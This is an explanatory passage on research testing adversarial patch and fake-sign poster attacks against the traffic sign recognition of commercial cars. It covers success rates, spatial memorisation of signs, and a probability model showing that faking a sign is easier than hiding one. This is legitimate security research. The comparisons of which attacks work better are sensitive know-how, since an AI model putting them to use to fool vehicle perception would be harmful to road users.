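Ningfei Wang, who led the SysAdv study, also led a test of commercial cars, reported in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). The team borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024 and drove them past patched signs on the roof of a car park. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed limit signs, and one both.

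The researchers used three published attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE), each designed on two publicly available detectors. They tried these on five pairings of car and sign type, testing each of the 30 resulting combinations three times. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack never worked. In the other two, it worked in all three runs. Both of these involved the stop sign and the car that recognised both types of sign. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the attacks' original papers.

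These two percentages measure different things, because the original papers mostly averaged over frames processed by research detectors, while the car test counted whole drives past a sign. The older figures also predicted poorly which attack would work. FTE had the highest reported transfer rate, 89.8%, but failed in all ten of its combinations, while one of the two successes came from RP2, which had the lowest rate, 18.9%.

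The 6.67% figure also applies only to an attacker who picks one of the tested patterns without knowing which will work. An attacker who could try all six patterns on each car would succeed on one of the five pairings of car and sign, or 20%. For stop signs alone, this attacker would defeat one of the two cars that recognise them. Counting success this way is closer to RobustBench's worst-case rule, and it makes the results of the same 90 drives look much less reassuring.

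Three runs is also a small sample. By the usual 95% bound, an attack that fails all three times could have a success rate as high as 63%, and one that succeeds all three times could have a rate as low as 37%. Wang and colleagues argue that more runs would probably not change the results, because each drive gives the car many chances to detect the sign. Those repeated chances make the results more convincing, but they don't replace more drives in different light.

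For safety, the researchers drove at only 5 miles per hour (8 km/h), which favoured the cars. An approach from 50 metres took about 22 seconds. At 25 miles per hour it would take 4.5 seconds, so the patch would have to fool the detector in far fewer frames. In the simulations of *AdROD* (2026), a car with an undefended detector stopped safely at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h when there was no patch. With a SysAdv patch, the car's performance worsened rapidly as speed increased.

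All the attacks on the production cars were transferred from other models. The researchers had no access to the cars' software and didn't adapt the patches to each car, so the tests set no upper limit on what a better-informed attacker could do. They also didn't test SysAdv. The results are good evidence that these published patches rarely work on these cars, but they don't show that the cars are safe.

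Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. Their estimate counts every car sold by the brands involved, but they tested only one model from each brand. Other models may use different cameras or software.

### Cars that remember signs

While investigating the failures, Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars keep a sign in memory until they have passed its location. They call this spatial memorisation. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. The three cars still treated the sign as present, whereas ordinary tracking typically keeps an object for at most three seconds after it disappears.

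To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must succeed at every moment when the car could detect and store it. To fake a sign, it needs to succeed only once. If an attack has probability $p$ of succeeding at each of $n$ moments, and the moments are independent, then

$$P(\text{hide})=p^n,\qquad P(\text{fake})=1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p=0.9$ and $n=20$, hiding works about 12% of the time, while faking is almost certain to work. Even with $p=0.1$, faking works 88% of the time.

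These success rates depend heavily on whether the moments are independent. If an attack either works at all 20 moments or fails at all of them, hiding and faking both succeed 90% of the time. Real cases probably lie between independence and this complete dependence, since the light and the printed pattern stay the same throughout an approach. The two successful combinations in the car tests suggest strong dependence or a $p$ very close to 1. With 22 independent moments and $p=0.9$, three successful drives in a row would happen only about once in a thousand attempts.

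The number of moments is uncertain too. It is roughly $d/(vt)$, where $d$ is the distance over which the detector can see the sign, $v$ is the car's speed and $t$ is the time the car needs to store a detection. At 25 miles per hour over 30 metres, 20 moments would require a $t$ of about 0.13 seconds, but the experiments show only that one second is enough. If the car needed the full second, there would be fewer than three moments, and the chance of hiding the sign would rise from 12% to about 75%.

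Wang and colleagues rescored the older attacks with a version of this model in which $p$ varies with distance, and averaged over several speeds and values of $t$. The table shows hiding attacks on the detectors they were designed for.

| Attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success against a car with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

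SIB also has a version that fakes stop signs. It succeeds only about a third as often per frame as the hiding version, but its estimated success against a car with memory is 87.6%, nearly twice the hiding version's. One improvement to fake signs raised average success per frame by about 22 points, but raised the model's estimate for a whole approach only from 98.2% to 100%.

Memory can't fully explain why the patches failed on production cars. The one car without sign memory resisted all six attacks, and the only car that any attack fooled had it. Differences between the cars' detectors and the ones used to design the patches probably mattered too. Switching memory on and off in the same car would separate the two causes, but would require the manufacturer's help.

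### Fake signs

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study with some of the same researchers, tested the easier kind of attack. It used an image generator to make posters that a detector reads as a particular sign but that people should not. One shows a ghost where a stop sign would have its lettering. The researchers tested the posters, which were 60 centimetres square, on the sign-recognition systems of two leading car brands. They report an overall success rate of 97%, compared with 6.67% for hidden signs. The cars, posters and sign types were not matched, so the difference can't all come from the cars' memory.

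On a research detector, the fake stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames on a sunny day and 47.8% at night. Ma and colleagues say that memory could raise the night-time success rate of an attack on a whole system to 100%. If each moment were independent, the chance of at least one success in five moments would be about 96%, so a high rate is plausible, but it would be lower if poor light made the poster fail for a whole approach. In a separate system-level test, their poster caused unnecessary emergency stops in every run, while earlier attacks caused none.

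A defence only has to restore one detection that the car can store when an attack hides a sign, but it has to work at every moment against a fake sign, because the car stores even a single false detection until it has driven past.
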